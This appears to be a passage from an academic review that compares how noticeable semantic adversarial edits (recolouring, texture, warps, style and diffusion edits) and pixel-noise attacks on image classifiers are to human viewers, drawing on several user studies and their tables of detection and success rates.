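Even a trained inspector would raise mostly false alarms if attacks were rare. Suppose that one picture in 1,000 is altered and that an inspector has the hit rate (42%) and false-alarm rate (2%) from the test at 16/255. Out of 100,000 pictures, the inspector would correctly flag 42 of the 100 altered ones and wrongly flag about 2,000 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 2% of the flags would be correct, compared with 95% in the experiment, solely because altered pictures are rarer.

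## Experiments that compare semantic and pixel-level changes directly

Viewers can often see pixel noise at the budgets attackers use, but this does not show whether they would notice a semantic edit less. To find out, researchers have to show both kinds of change to similar people, ask the same question about each, and choose how strong to make them. The choice of strength can decide the result, because any change can be made invisible or obvious by adjusting its strength.

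### Why equal success is the right basis

An attacker makes a change stronger in order to fool the victim model more often. The useful comparison is therefore between the changes that two attacks need to reach the same success rate. If V_A(s) is the share of people who notice attack A at the strength that gives it a success rate of s, then A is less noticeable than B at that rate if

V_A(s) < V_B(s).

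Comparing how often viewers notice two kinds of change can mislead when the changes fool the model at different rates. Suppose faint noise fools a model on 90% of pictures and 10% of viewers notice it, while a mild recolouring fools the model on 40% and 5% of viewers notice it. To reach 90%, an attacker would have to strengthen the recolouring, and half the viewers might then notice it.

Success also has to mean the same thing for both attacks. Making a model give one chosen wrong answer is harder than causing any mistake, and an attacker needs more noise to fool a model trained to resist it. When the attacker has full access to an undefended model, nearly every attack succeeds almost every time, so a comparison is only fair if each attack uses about the weakest change that works.

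### Choosing the more realistic picture

Bhattad and colleagues compared their colour attack (cAdv) and texture attack (tAdv) with the stAdv warps and two pixel-noise attacks, BIM and C&W. BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats small FGSM steps and keeps every change within an L∞ limit. C&W, by Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest noise that produces the wrong answer. All the attacks targeted ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with no defence, and each fooled it at least 99% of the time.

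The researchers used the same 200 photographs for each attack. Online workers saw an altered and an unaltered picture for three seconds, then had up to five minutes to pick the realistic one. At least ten workers judged each pair. In total, 598 workers completed at least one round, and the researchers excluded anyone who finished in under 30 seconds. An attack's score is the share of pairs in which workers picked the altered picture, so a score of 0.5 means they could not tell which picture was altered.

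| Change | Average L∞, in levels out of 255 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| C&W noise | 14 | 0.506 |
| BIM noise | 13 | 0.497 |
| BIM noise, strengthened | 54 | 0.355 |
| BIM noise, strengthened further | 88 | 0.332 |
| Warps (stAdv) | — | 0.470 |
| Colour (cAdv), mildest setting | 108 | 0.476 |
| Colour (cAdv), strongest setting | — | 0.427 |
| Texture (tAdv), mildest setting | 50 | 0.433 |
| Texture (tAdv), strongest setting | 80 | 0.406 |

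One table in the paper swaps the scores of C&W and the weaker BIM noise, but the text and two other tables agree with the order given here. The scores of 0.476 for colour and 0.433 for texture are for the mildest settings, although the paper calls them averages. Workers found these edits hard to spot, picking the unaltered picture only 52% of the time for the mildest colour changes and 57% for the mildest texture changes. For weak noise they did no better than guessing. Noise was therefore slightly less noticeable than the colour and texture changes when the attacks fooled this model at nearly equal rates.

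Strengthening the noise reversed the result. Bhattad and colleagues relaxed BIM's limit to bring its L∞ norm closer to that of their own attacks, and workers then rejected the noisy pictures much more often than the edited ones. But BIM had already fooled the classifier every time at 13 levels, so an attacker would have no reason to use 54 or 88. The adjustment also considered only L∞, and by the paper's L2 figures, noise at 54 levels was between 1.2 and 2.9 times as large as the edits. The result confirms that a norm cannot rank different kinds of change by visibility, but it does not show that colour and texture edits hide an attack better than noise does.

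Noise might lose its advantage if images were processed before reaching the model. After JPEG compression, BIM's success rate fell to 13% and that of the warps to 18%, compared with 38% to 52% for the colour attack and 31% to 36% for the texture attack. To succeed as often as the edits, the noise would have to be stronger, and the study did not measure how visible it would be at that strength. The colour attack's settings show the same trade-off, since the version that succeeded most often after compression also had the lowest score of the four.

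The scores probably measure how real the pictures looked more than whether workers could detect a difference. Each attack had 600 distinct pairs but only 200 altered pictures, so an altered picture must have been paired with several different pictures. The results for separate classes also suggest this. Across four attacks, workers picked altered pictures of mergansers, a kind of duck, 58% to 75% of the time, but altered photocopiers only 25% to 39% of the time. If workers had always compared an altered picture with its original, an invisible change would have scored about 50% in every class. Apparently, they often compared a duck with something else and preferred the duck. The average scores are still comparable because every attack used the same photographs, but a score near 0.5 does not mean that people would miss the change if they saw the altered picture beside its original.

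Xiao and colleagues paired each warped picture with its original. The two appeared side by side for two seconds, and participants then chose the more realistic one with no time limit. Ninety-three people made 2,740 choices about 600 pictures and picked the warped version 47.0% of the time, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. This is close to the score of 0.470 for warps in the later study. Even the top of the margin is below 50%, so people tended to prefer the originals slightly. That is consistent with the claim that the pictures are "almost indistinguishable", but not with complete invisibility.

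People judged adversarial portraits reasonable more often when the attack edited facial attributes than when it added noise. Qiu and colleagues showed people an original portrait with an adversarial one and asked which looked reasonable. In 2,620 responses from 77 participants, people chose the portraits with edited attributes 39.1% of the time and those with C&W noise 30.3% of the time. Both attacks had to make a face-verification system accept the portrait as another person, at a strict threshold where it would wrongly match fewer than one in 10,000 pairs. This probably required much stronger noise than causing a single mistake by an undefended classifier, the setting in which C&W noise scored 0.506.

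The question also favoured the edits, because a portrait with a new hair colour can look reasonable even to a viewer who notices the change. The result is good evidence that a plausible edit can look more natural than noise when the attack is difficult, but it is not good evidence that people overlook the edit.

### Detecting a difference between two versions

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, asked people whether two pictures differed. Participants saw an original and its altered version in random order for one second each, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second between them, and then answered "same" or "different". Some pairs were identical, and participants called only 4.1% of these different.

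The study tested seven attacks at three strengths each and collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Three of the attacks were L∞ noise, L2 noise and warps. A fourth changed the numbers that describe a picture in the JPEG format, and a fifth, ReColorAdv, recoloured the whole picture with a single function. The last two, PPGD and LPA, search for pixel changes within a limit on LPIPS, the distance based on network features.

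For each attack, the researchers used a classifier trained on adversarial images from that attack. The table gives the share of pairs that people called different, with the attack's success rate in brackets.

| Attack | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ noise (2, 4 and 8 levels) | 7% (30.4%) | 11% (44.3%) | 39% (55.7%) |
| L2 noise | 8% (40.6%) | 12% (59.0%) | 51% (88.5%) |
| JPEG | 6% (19.5%) | 16% (25.2%) | 51% (44.0%) |
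| Warps (stAdv) | 8% (28.1%) | 17% (34.7%) | 37% (55.4%) |
| Recolouring (ReColorAdv) | 14% (14.8%) | 42% (30.8%) | 75% (71.1%) |
| PPGD | 7% (47.9%) | 9% (68.6%) | 25% (91.8%) |
| LPA | 14% (76.5%) | 27% (98.4%) | 45% (100.0%) |

At an attack success rate of about 30%, people noticed recolouring in 42% of image pairs and L∞ noise in only 7%. Recolouring was also more noticeable than noise at higher success rates. People noticed it in three quarters of pairs at a 71% success rate, and noticed L2 noise in about half at 88.5%. Warps and L∞ noise were almost equally noticeable at a success rate of about 55%, but people noticed L2 noise in only 12% of pairs at a 59% success rate.

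Laidlaw and colleagues plotted how often people detected each attack against how often it succeeded, and concluded that L2 noise was the strongest of the five conventional attacks relative to its visibility. PPGD and LPA were stronger still, but they also alter individual pixels, so their success is not evidence in favor of semantic edits.

The success rates need correcting because they appear to include pictures that the classifier got wrong even without an attack. At medium strength, they almost exactly equal 100% minus the classifier's accuracy under attack. The classifiers' accuracy on unaltered pictures also varied, from 75.3% for the one trained on L2 noise to 90.1% for the one trained on recolouring.

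Subtracting these errors does not make the semantic attacks compare better with L∞ noise. Medium recolouring reduced accuracy by about 21 percentage points, and people noticed it in 42% of pairs. Medium L∞ noise reduced accuracy by 26 points, and people noticed it in 11%. The subtraction affects the warps more than the recolouring. Medium warps and small L∞ noise each reduced accuracy by about 12 points, but people noticed the warps in 17% of pairs and the noise in 7%.

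Another objection is that each attack targeted a different classifier. However, the study also tested the medium-strength attacks on a single classifier, which was trained on LPIPS-bounded images and on none of the five conventional attacks. Its accuracy was 45.0% under L∞ noise and 45.1% under recolouring, so the two attacks were about equally successful. At these strengths, the detection rates were 11% for the noise and 42% for the recolouring. This is strong evidence that the recolouring was easier to notice, but the test was not quite direct because participants saw images computed for other classifiers.

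The result applies to recolouring with no rule about which colours are plausible. Unlike cAdv, ReColorAdv does not try to keep skies blue or roads grey, so a colour attack with such a rule might do better. But participants only had to notice that the colours had changed, not judge whether they looked natural, so a large change could still be noticeable even if the new colour was plausible. The blank screen hides the flicker that would reveal a small local edit, but it does much less to hide a colour shift across the whole picture.

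Viewing time also matters in such comparisons. In *SSTA* (2023), whose attack warps only the most prominent part of a picture, participants had 100 seconds per image, with the clean picture on the left and altered or identical versions on the right. They picked out more than 90% of the stAdv warps, compared with about 55% for AdvDrop, which removes image detail, and 30% for Chroma-shift, which warps only the colour information. In an earlier test, people who chose between warped pictures and originals after a two-second view picked the original only 53% of the time.

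The warps may have been stronger in *SSTA*, but the different tasks alone could explain much of the gap. Someone who sees that a line has moved may not know which version is the real photograph. The lower rate for Chroma-shift also makes sense, since people see fine detail in brightness much better than in colour.

### How closely LPIPS followed the answers

To calculate LPIPS, Laidlaw and colleagues passed each picture through a network and recorded its responses at several layers. At each position in a layer, they rescaled the responses to a total length of 1, then adjusted for the size of the layer, so that large layers did not dominate. If φ(x) is the resulting list of numbers for picture x, the distance is

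d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

The original version of LPIPS also gives each network response a weight learned from human judgements, but the researchers left these weights out. They then compared the average distance for each attack and strength with how often people noticed the change. The correlation was 0.94 with AlexNet, an early image classifier, and slightly lower with ResNet-50. Even distances from an untrained network with random parameters correlated better with people's answers than the L2 norm did.

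This correlation is between averages, so it does not show that LPIPS can predict whether people will notice a change to a particular picture. It also covers three strengths of every attack, and any sensible distance should increase with attack strength, so some correlation is expected. A better test is whether LPIPS puts different kinds of change on the same scale, which the L2 norm does less well.

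Attacks with the same LPIPS limit can differ in how visible their changes are. At the medium limit of 0.5, people noticed PPGD's changes in 9% of pairs and LPA's in 27%. Part of this gap may be because PPGD used less of its allowance. Laidlaw and colleagues describe LPA as "remaining imperceptible" while it reduced their most robust classifier to 2.4% accuracy, but that accuracy was measured at the medium limit, where people called LPA's image pairs different more than six times as often as identical pairs.

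### Victim models that resist noise

Noise is less effective against a classifier trained on noisy pictures. *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features* (Xu, Tao and Zhang, 2022) tested eight attacks on an undefended ResNet-50 and on a larger network, ResNet-152, trained on adversarial images. The attacks included BIM, the stAdv warps, the colour and texture attack by Bhattad's group, and an attack that changes a picture's style by altering the average and spread of a network's internal responses.

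Their own attack, D²B, changes pixels but limits the effect on individual neurons, the units that make up the network. For each neuron i, they recorded its responses to the training pictures and calculated C_i(y), the share of those responses that are no higher than y. If the original picture gives a response of y and the altered one gives y′, the attack tries to keep

|C_i(y′) − C_i(y)| ≤ ε.

A neuron's response can change only a little if it is near the middle of its usual range, because many training pictures gave similar responses. An unusually high response can change more. D²B can therefore alter some pixels a lot, but it tends to follow existing shapes and textures, such as an animal's fur. Its changes fall between semantic and pixel-level ones, since nobody could name what is altered but the changes don't look like noise spread over the picture.

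For each attack setting, people saw 100 pairs of images, each a photograph and its altered version. They had five seconds per pair and chose the image that looked unreal. Three people judged each pair. The main comparison covered 37 settings and involved 252 people, and additional experiments brought the total to 282. The preference rate is the share of choices in which people took the altered image for the real one, so 50% again corresponds to guessing. With 300 choices per setting, a difference of less than about 8 percentage points between two settings could easily be due to chance.

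On the undefended classifier, the attacks had to produce a chosen wrong answer. BIM noise of about 5 levels did so every time and had a preference rate of 45%. The colour and texture attack had a success rate of 97% after 500 optimisation steps, but a preference rate of only 14%. Since nearly every attack can succeed against such a model, Xu and colleagues also compared how decisively each one won, using the gap

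L_t(x′) − max L_i(x′), over all i ≠ t,

where L_i is the score that the classifier gives to class i and t is the chosen wrong class. The semantic attacks tended to have smaller gaps than BIM or D²B as well as lower preference rates.

On the classifier with adversarial training, an attack only had to push the right answer out of the top five. BIM noise of about 5 levels now succeeded 37% of the time. The milder version of the style attack had a similar preference rate but succeeded 66% of the time, so it was more effective for a given level of visibility. D²B did better than both, with a success rate of 97% and a preference rate of about 36%. The colour and texture attack also succeeded almost 100% of the time, but people identified the altered picture nearly every time (a preference rate of 4%).

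The style attack's advantage over BIM may depend on how the classifier was trained. A classifier trained to resist pixel noise forces BIM to use stronger noise, but it does not necessarily resist changes of style. Laidlaw and colleagues avoided this bias by training each classifier against the attack it would face, and found that noise usually had the advantage.

### Edits to generated pictures

In *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues compared coarse and fine edits made through StyleGAN, a generator that builds a picture in layers. Its style inputs control broad properties, such as the camera's viewpoint, the furniture in a bedroom or the colours of materials. Its noise inputs, which are grids of random numbers fed in at every layer, control small details. The study's "noise-based" images were made by changing these noise inputs,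 which alters details of the generated scene instead of adding noise to the pixels. The researchers saw no high-frequency pattern in these images like that of ordinary adversarial noise.

The attack adjusted either the style or the noise inputs until the classifier made a mistake, so the two versions were equally successful. Workers judged whether images of scenes, cars and cats were real or fake. They judged 74.7% of the unaltered generated images to be real, compared with 74.3% of the noise-based and 70.8% of the style-based adversarial images. Each group contained 2,400 images.

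Fine changes to details made almost no difference to how often people judged the pictures real, while changes of style made them do so slightly less often. The comparison measures only how the attack affected generated pictures, and people judged 74.7% of these real before they were altered. Poursaeed and colleagues also included 2,400 real photographs, but they do not report how many of the photographs people judged real. Without that figure, it is unclear whether the generated pictures were nearly as convincing as photographs or much less so.

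Both kinds of edit almost always preserved the label. Three workers classified each image, and their majority answer was correct for 99.7% of the noise-based images and 98.7% of the style-based ones. Both were also tested on a classifier with a mathematical guarantee against small L2 changes. The style-based images reduced its accuracy from 63.1% to 21.7%, while the noise-based images reduced it to 37.8%. As with the colour attack, the more noticeable edits also reduced a defended model's accuracy more.

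### Where the results conflict

The table includes only comparisons between semantic changes and ordinary pixel noise. Warps are grouped with the semantic changes because they alter shape, although they may be too slight for anyone to describe.

| Comparison | Less noticeable | Strength | Victim model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattad and colleagues: colour, texture and warps against weak noise | Noise, by a small margin | All succeed at least 99% of the time | Undefended ResNet-50 |
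| Same study: colour and texture against strengthened noise | Colour and texture | Noise of 54 to 88 levels, far more than it needed | Undefended ResNet-50 |
| Qiu and colleagues: face attributes against C&W noise | Face attributes | Same strict matching threshold | Face verification |
| Laidlaw and colleagues: recolouring against L∞ noise | Noise, by a wide margin | Success of about 30% | Each trained against its own attack |
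| Same study: warps against L∞ noise | About equal, or noise after subtracting the classifiers' ordinary errors | Success of about 55%, or an accuracy loss of about 12 points | Each trained against its own attack |
| Xu and colleagues: colour and texture against noise | Noise, by a wide margin | Success of 97% to 100% | Undefended ResNet-50 |
| Same study: style against noise | Style, for its success rate | Similar preference rates, with success of 66% and 37% | ResNet-152 with adversarial training |

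Noise does best when the attacked model is easy to fool, because very little noise is enough. Semantic changes did better when the noise was stronger than necessary, when the attack had to meet a strict face-matching requirement, and when the classifier had been trained to resist noise. Only the last two are problems an attacker would really face. They suggest that semantic changes can be the better choice when a defence or a demanding goal makes faint noise ineffective, but each result comes from a single study with its own kind of edit.

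The results conflict most directly on the attack by Bhattad's group. People chose its pictures 41% to 48% of the time in the group's own study, but only 14% of the time in the study by Xu and colleagues, which tested the same type of undefended classifier. The 14% rate was obtained with 500 optimisation steps, whereas the original texture attack stopped after one to three rounds of 14 steps, so the pictures in Xu's study had probably changed more. Xu's participants also compared each picture with its original, which makes an odd colour or texture easier to notice. Fazlija and colleagues later collected ratings for cAdv that also conflicted with Bhattad's results, even though their participants did not see the originals.

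## Whether people take semantically edited images for real photographs

Those ratings come from SCOOTER, in which Fazlija and colleagues asked 346 people to rate how real individual pictures looked. Half of the pictures had been altered, each by one of six semantic attacks. On average, participants rated the altered pictures from every attack as modified and the unaltered photographs as real.

### Pictures, participants and instructions

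The victim model was a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial images with changes of up to 4/255, which makes it harder to fool than the standard version. The researchers began with 50,000 ImageNet photographs and kept the 39,394 that showed exactly one object the classifier could name. From each class they took the pictures that the victim classified most confidently, then removed any with watermarks, filters or other visible modifications. This left 2,966 photographs, usually three per class. The researchers ran each attack on all of them, counted any wrong answer from the victim as a success, and showed participants only the successful images.

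Three of the attacks change colours: Hosseini and Poovendran's uniform hue shift, cAdv and Natural Color Fool. The other three, ACA, DiffAttack and AdvPP, use diffusion models. DiffAttack keeps the model's attention maps, which record how parts of the picture relate to each other, close to those of the original. AdvPP draws pictures at random with probability proportional to

p_victim(x) × p_distance(x).

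The first factor is large when the victim model misclassifies image x, and the second is large when x resembles the original in content.

The researchers invited 599 people over the six experiments and kept the ratings of 346. In four experiments, the exclusions and usable participants add up to more than the number of people invited, so some people were probably counted under two reasons for exclusion. The colour-vision test required correct answers for all five images, four of which hid a digit visible only by its colour. Many participants failed because they did not choose "I don't see a digit" for the empty image, which suggests carelessness more than colour blindness.

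Each participant rated 50 altered pictures, 50 unaltered pictures, and six that tested attention. Three of these were badly corrupted photographs, which an attentive person should have rated at least "probably modified". The other three contained written instructions to choose a particular answer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two of the six.

*How Real Is Real?* (Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues, 2024), an earlier plan for the study, proposed a slider from −100 to +100 and 690 people per attack, enough for at least ten ratings of every picture. The final study used a five-point scale and 50 to 74 people per attack. That many people is enough to estimate an attack's average rating, but many individual pictures received few ratings.

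Participants knew what to look for. The job advertisement was titled "How good are you at detecting modified images?" The instructions listed recolouring, unnatural colours, noise and unusually sharp edges as signs of modification, and showed example pictures. Fazlija and colleagues wanted to avoid priming participants, but this advice prepared them for the traces that colour attacks leave. The instructions also explained that the real photographs dated from the early 2000s and could look blurred or yellowish. Participants had to turn their screens to full brightness, and correct answers improved their position on a leaderboard. They spent an average of six to eight seconds on each picture.

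### How real the pictures looked

The table includes a seventh experiment, in which another 50 people rated pictures from GA-DMI-FSA, an attack by F. Liu and colleagues. This is a transfer attack, which computes its changes on substitute models without access to the model it targets. It stops at the smallest change that fools a separate group of models. Higher ratings mean the pictures looked more real, and 0 means "unsure".

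| Attack | Success rate | Altered pictures | Real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA-DMI-FSA | 3.6% | −0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| Uniform hue shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

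On average, people rated images from AdvPP and the transfer attack about halfway between "unsure" and "probably modified", and those from cAdv and Natural Color Fool close to "definitely modified". The researchers' descriptions of the images fit these ratings. Natural Color Fool often applied strong colours to the whole picture, such as unrealistic reds in one photograph of a lizard. cAdv left distinct patches of colour, and the hue shift produced a subtler greyish tint. DiffAttack made some textures unnaturally smooth and damaged written text. AdvPP slightly sharpened edges and distorted backgrounds.

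The average rating of the real photographs ranged from 0.49 to 1.03 across experiments, even though they all came from the same collection. It was lowest when the altered pictures were hardest to spot. Participants in the AdvPP and ACA experiments also took longer, about 23 minutes compared with 18 to 19 in the other four main experiments. People apparently became more suspicious of every picture when they couldn't easily find the edits. The gap in average rating between altered and real pictures is therefore a better way to compare attacks than the altered pictures' rating alone. By this measure, ACA did slightly better than the hue shift, although its altered pictures had a lower average rating.

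Across the seven attacks, those that fooled the model more often generally produced pictures that looked less real. The Spearman correlation between the average success rate and the average rating of altered pictures is −0.89, where −1 means that the two rankings are exactly opposite. This suggests that success rate is related to how imperceptible an attack's changes are, although Fazlija and colleagues conclude that the two do not correlate. Seven attacks of such different kinds cannot establish a general rule, but we would expect this pattern if stronger edits are both more effective and easier to see.

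AdvPP's good result may therefore be partly due to its low success rate. It fooled the victim model with only 241 of the 2,966 photographs, and participants saw none of its failures. To succeed as often as Natural Color Fool, it would probably have to change the photographs much more, and nobody has measured how real those pictures would look.

Some participants may also have recognised altered pictures by their format. AdvPP generates images of 256 by 256 pixels and DiffAttack works at 224 by 224, whereas the real photographs generally kept their original dimensions. If this difference was visible on screen, a square shape or slight blur could have revealed an altered picture regardless of the edit.

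### The equivalence test and its margin

The equivalence test counted an attack's pictures as equally real only if it ruled out a difference of 0.2 points or more in either direction. No attack passed, because the test never ruled out that participants found the photographs more real by that much (p-values were at or very near 1). It did rule out, for every attack, that they found the altered pictures more real by that much.

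The gaps in ratings are between five and nearly fourteen times the margin, which is evidence that people rated the real photographs higher by more than the margin. Fazlija and colleagues infer this from the failed equivalence tests, but a failed test is not enough to show it, because a study with very few participants would usually fail too.

Imprecise data cannot explain even the smallest gap. For the transfer attack, the failed part of the test had a p-value of 0.99985, so the reverse test, of whether the true gap could be as small as 0.2, would give 0.00015. The two reported p-values imply a standard error of about 0.2 and a 90% confidence interval for the gap of roughly 0.65 to 1.35, the lower end of which is more than three times the margin.

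A difference of 0.2 points is small. The average would fall by that much if one picture in twenty went from "definitely real" to "definitely modified" and the other ratings stayed the same. In the simulations used to set the margin, the average rating of real photographs varied most in the hue-shift experiment, where it ranged from 0.75 to 1.11 across random groups of 50, around an overall mean of 0.92.

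These groups vary less than independent groups would, because any two sets of 50 people drawn from the same 74 share at least 26. Correcting for this overlap raises the standard deviation of the average from about 0.04 to about 0.06, which is still well below the margin. However, an attack could pass the test even if some of its edits were obvious, because the test compares only averages, and pictures that look unusually real could offset the obvious ones.

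### Why cAdv looked convincing in one study and modified in another

Bhattad and colleagues found that people could barely pick out pictures from their colour attack, but SCOOTER's participants rated such pictures close to "definitely modified". The table compares the two studies. Its score from Bhattad and colleagues is for the settings that SCOOTER also used, which were not the mildest.

| | Bhattad and colleagues | Fazlija and colleagues |
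|---|---|---|
| Victim model | Undefended ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with adversarial training |
| Attacker's goal | One chosen wrong class | Any wrong class |
| Success rate | 99.8% | 30.8% |
| Photographs | 200 from 10 classes | 2,966 from nearly 1,000 classes |
| Display | Two pictures for three seconds | One picture, no time limit |
| Question | Which picture is realistic? | How likely is it that this picture is modified? |
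| Result | People chose the altered picture 47.3% of the time | Average of −1.67, against 0.92 for real photographs |

If SCOOTER's ratings are roughly normally distributed, the averages and spreads in the cAdv experiment imply that people would rate a random real photograph above a random recoloured one about 96% of the time. By comparison, people in the study by Bhattad's group chose the unaltered picture only 53% of the time.

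The victim model probably explains much of this difference. The attack adjusts the colours until the model gives the chosen answer and its confidence settles, so it can stop early if the model is easy to fool. When Bhattad and colleagues tested their pictures on a larger network with adversarial training, only 12.5% fooled it. Mild recolouring therefore rarely fools such a model, and attacking it with the same settings can lead to much larger colour changes. SCOOTER's attack had the easier goal of causing any mistake, but its low success rate shows that this did not make up for the stronger victim model.

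SCOOTER made the attack even harder by using the photographs that the victim model classified most confidently, while the study by Bhattad's group required only that the model classify them correctly. SCOOTER also removed photographs with filters or watermarks, which made its unaltered pictures look more convincing and widened the gap in ratings.

One would expect the task format to have the opposite effect. People who can compare two pictures usually do better than people who must judge each one alone, because they need only decide which looks worse. The earlier study may have reduced this advantage by showing pictures for three seconds and by pairing altered pictures with different scenes. The questions also differed. Someone might find a photograph with an odd tint realistic, but SCOOTER told participants that unnatural colours counted as modifications.

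Guessing could have pulled the earlier study's scores towards 50%. Workers in that study preferred pictures with very strong noise 33% of the time, which suggests that some of them were guessing. If the noise was obvious to everyone who paid attention, about two thirds of all answers must have been guesses. Even then, the attentive workers would have chosen the recoloured pictures about 42% of the time, so guessing does not come close to explaining the conflict.

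SCOOTER's screening doesn't explain it either. For the cAdv experiment, the researchers let seven people who had identified only four of the six practice edits take part, and analysed them separately. Adding them to the 61 regular participants changed the average rating for altered pictures from −1.67 to −1.65. The seven must have rated the altered pictures about −1.4 on average and the real ones about 0.6. Even people who failed the usual check could see that these pictures were modified. But they had read the same instructions as everyone else, so their ratings don't show how an unprepared viewer would react.

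Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the pictures looked worse in their study than in the original paper because the victim model was stronger and because the examples in that paper were favourably chosen. The choice of examples could explain why the published pictures look better, but not why workers had trouble with the full set of 200 photographs. In Xu's study, people spotted most pictures from the colour and texture attack even when it targeted an undefended classifier, after a long optimisation, which suggests that the victim model is not the whole explanation.

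The most likely explanation is that SCOOTER's participants saw stronger edits and knew better what to look for. To separate these causes, researchers would have to show the original 200 pictures to people under SCOOTER's rules, giving one group the usual instructions and another group neutral ones.

### Realness and success against other models

Fazlija and colleagues tested whether pictures that fool more models look more obviously altered. They gave the pictures from the six main attacks to four classifiers without adversarial training, counted how many classifiers each picture fooled, and compared that count with the picture's average human rating.

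The number of classifiers a picture fooled was weakly related to how real it looked. Spearman correlations ranged from −0.16 for DiffAttack to 0.08 for cAdv. DiffAttack's pictures looked slightly less real the more classifiers they fooled. The 95% confidence intervals for the hue shift, Natural Color Fool and AdvPP included zero. Natural Color Fool's pictures were the most obviously edited, yet 61% of them fooled none of the four classifiers.

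These figures probably understate any real relation, because many pictures had very few ratings. Pictures from Natural Color Fool averaged fewer than two ratings each, and those from DiffAttack and ACA averaged just over two. An average of so few ratings depends heavily on who happened to see the picture, which weakens any correlation. The hue-shift pictures also varied little in how many other classifiers they fooled, since 92% fooled none, and this limits any correlation too.

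The weak correlations do not support Fazlija and colleagues' conclusion that their findings extend beyond one victim model, because every picture in the analysis came from an attack on the same robust classifier. The correlations describe how those pictures affect other models, so they cannot show how visible the edits would have been if the attacker had targeted an undefended model and stopped as soon as that model failed.

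ACA's images fooled all four classifiers 53% of the time, far more often than those of any other attack. But the researchers describe them as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object drawn abstractly. Some of the classifiers' answers may therefore have been reasonable descriptions of the changed images. SCOOTER's definition of a successful attack requires people to give both versions the same label, but participants only rated how real the images looked and never named the object.

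### Comparing edits with noise

Fooling SCOOTER's robust victim model required larger edits, but it would also have required stronger noise. The study's participants did not rate any norm-bounded noise attacks, so it cannot show whether edited or noisy images would look more real at the same attack success rate.

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) made such a comparison with pictures generated from scratch. They trained a generator that turns a list of random numbers and a class label into a picture. The attacker chooses a handwritten digit for it to generate, then adjusts the numbers until the classifier labels the picture as a different digit. A penalty keeps the numbers close to their random starting values, so that the search doesn't produce the same picture every time. The two classifiers they attacked had mathematical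 guarantees against small pixel changes.

This attack does not start from an original picture, so the researchers needed people to establish the correct label. Five online workers labelled each picture and could answer "N/A" if it showed no valid digit. The majority chose the intended digit for 86.6% of the pictures made for one classifier and 88.8% of those made for the other, compared with 99.6% for real handwritten digits. The rates were lowest for the digit 1, at 48% and 57%, so the generator's label is not a reliable substitute for human judgement.

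Song and colleagues then strengthened ordinary PGD noise until it fooled the classifiers about as often as the generated pictures did. This meant changing pixels by up to 79 levels out of 255 for one classifier and 51 for the other. Workers saw an adversarial picture beside a randomly chosen real digit and had to say which was artificial, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Victim model | Generated pictures identified | Noisy pictures identified |
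|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 76.8% | 92.9% |
| Second classifier | 78.2% | 87.6% |

People could tell the generated digits from real ones (sensitivity d′ of about 1.0 and 1.1), but they found the noisy digits easier to spot (about 2.1 and 1.6). This agrees with the earlier comparisons in which semantic changes did better against models that resist noise. The result may not carry over to photographs, because strong noise stands out against the plain black background of a handwritten digit, and the generator has much less detail to get right than it would in a photograph of a room or a street.

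## Effects of perturbations on what people see in an image

A perturbation can influence what people report seeing even if they don't notice it. Researchers test for this by checking whether people's answers shift towards the class that the attacker wanted the model to output.

### Pictures flashed for a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues looked for this shift in their experiment with briefly flashed pictures. Thirty-eight people each completed between 140 and 950 trials. In each session, they had to tell dogs from cats, spiders from snakes, or broccoli from cabbage.

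Nobody can read out the parameters of a person's visual system, so the researchers computed noise that fooled ten networks at once, hoping it would also work on people. They placed a filter in front of the networks to imitate how human eyesight blurs away from the centre of gaze. The noise, with a strength of 32 levels out of 255, fooled two further networks on 57% to 89% of pictures, depending on the class and condition. The same noise turned upside down was a suitable control because it changed these networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures.

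Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that people made more mistakes with the adversarial noise than with the flipped noise. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in error rates was 4 to 9 percentage points. Not everyone showed the effect. Accuracy was lower with the adversarial noise in 61 of 91 cases, counting each person once for every pair of classes they worked on, compared with about 45 expected by chance.

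A higher error rate doesn't prove that people saw traces of the wrong class. Noise computed for a particular picture may instead cover the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, while flipped noise covers other parts of the picture. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 online participants unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was still 13.5% with the adversarial noise and 8.9% with the control, so covered details may explain part of the original effect.

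The trials without a correct answer largely avoid this problem, because covering parts of an aeroplane gives viewers no reason to answer "dog" rather than "cat". For all three pairs of classes, people chose the class that the noise favoured in significantly more than half of these trials. The noise was slightly stronger here, at 40 levels, and the preference was significant only among the quicker answers.

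### Choosing between two versions of one photograph

Most attacks use noise weaker than 32 levels, and people usually have more than 63 milliseconds to look at a picture. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran three experiments with weaker noise and no time limit.

To detect a faint influence without time pressure, the researchers showed participants two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a given class. For example, participants might see two versions of an omelette photograph and be asked, "Which image looks more cat-like?" They can choose either one without denying that it shows an omelette. Because the underlying photograph is the same, any consistent preference must come from the noise.

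The table shows how the researchers built the pairs. The bias is the percentage of choices for the version the networks favoured, minus 50, averaged over all noise strengths.

| Version that the networks favour | Other version | Question | Participants | Bias in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise towards the photograph's own class | Noise away from that class | Which looks more like its own class? | 389 | 3 to 5 |
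| Noise towards a wrong class | The same noise, mirrored left to right | Which looks more like the wrong class? | 396 | 5 to 7 |
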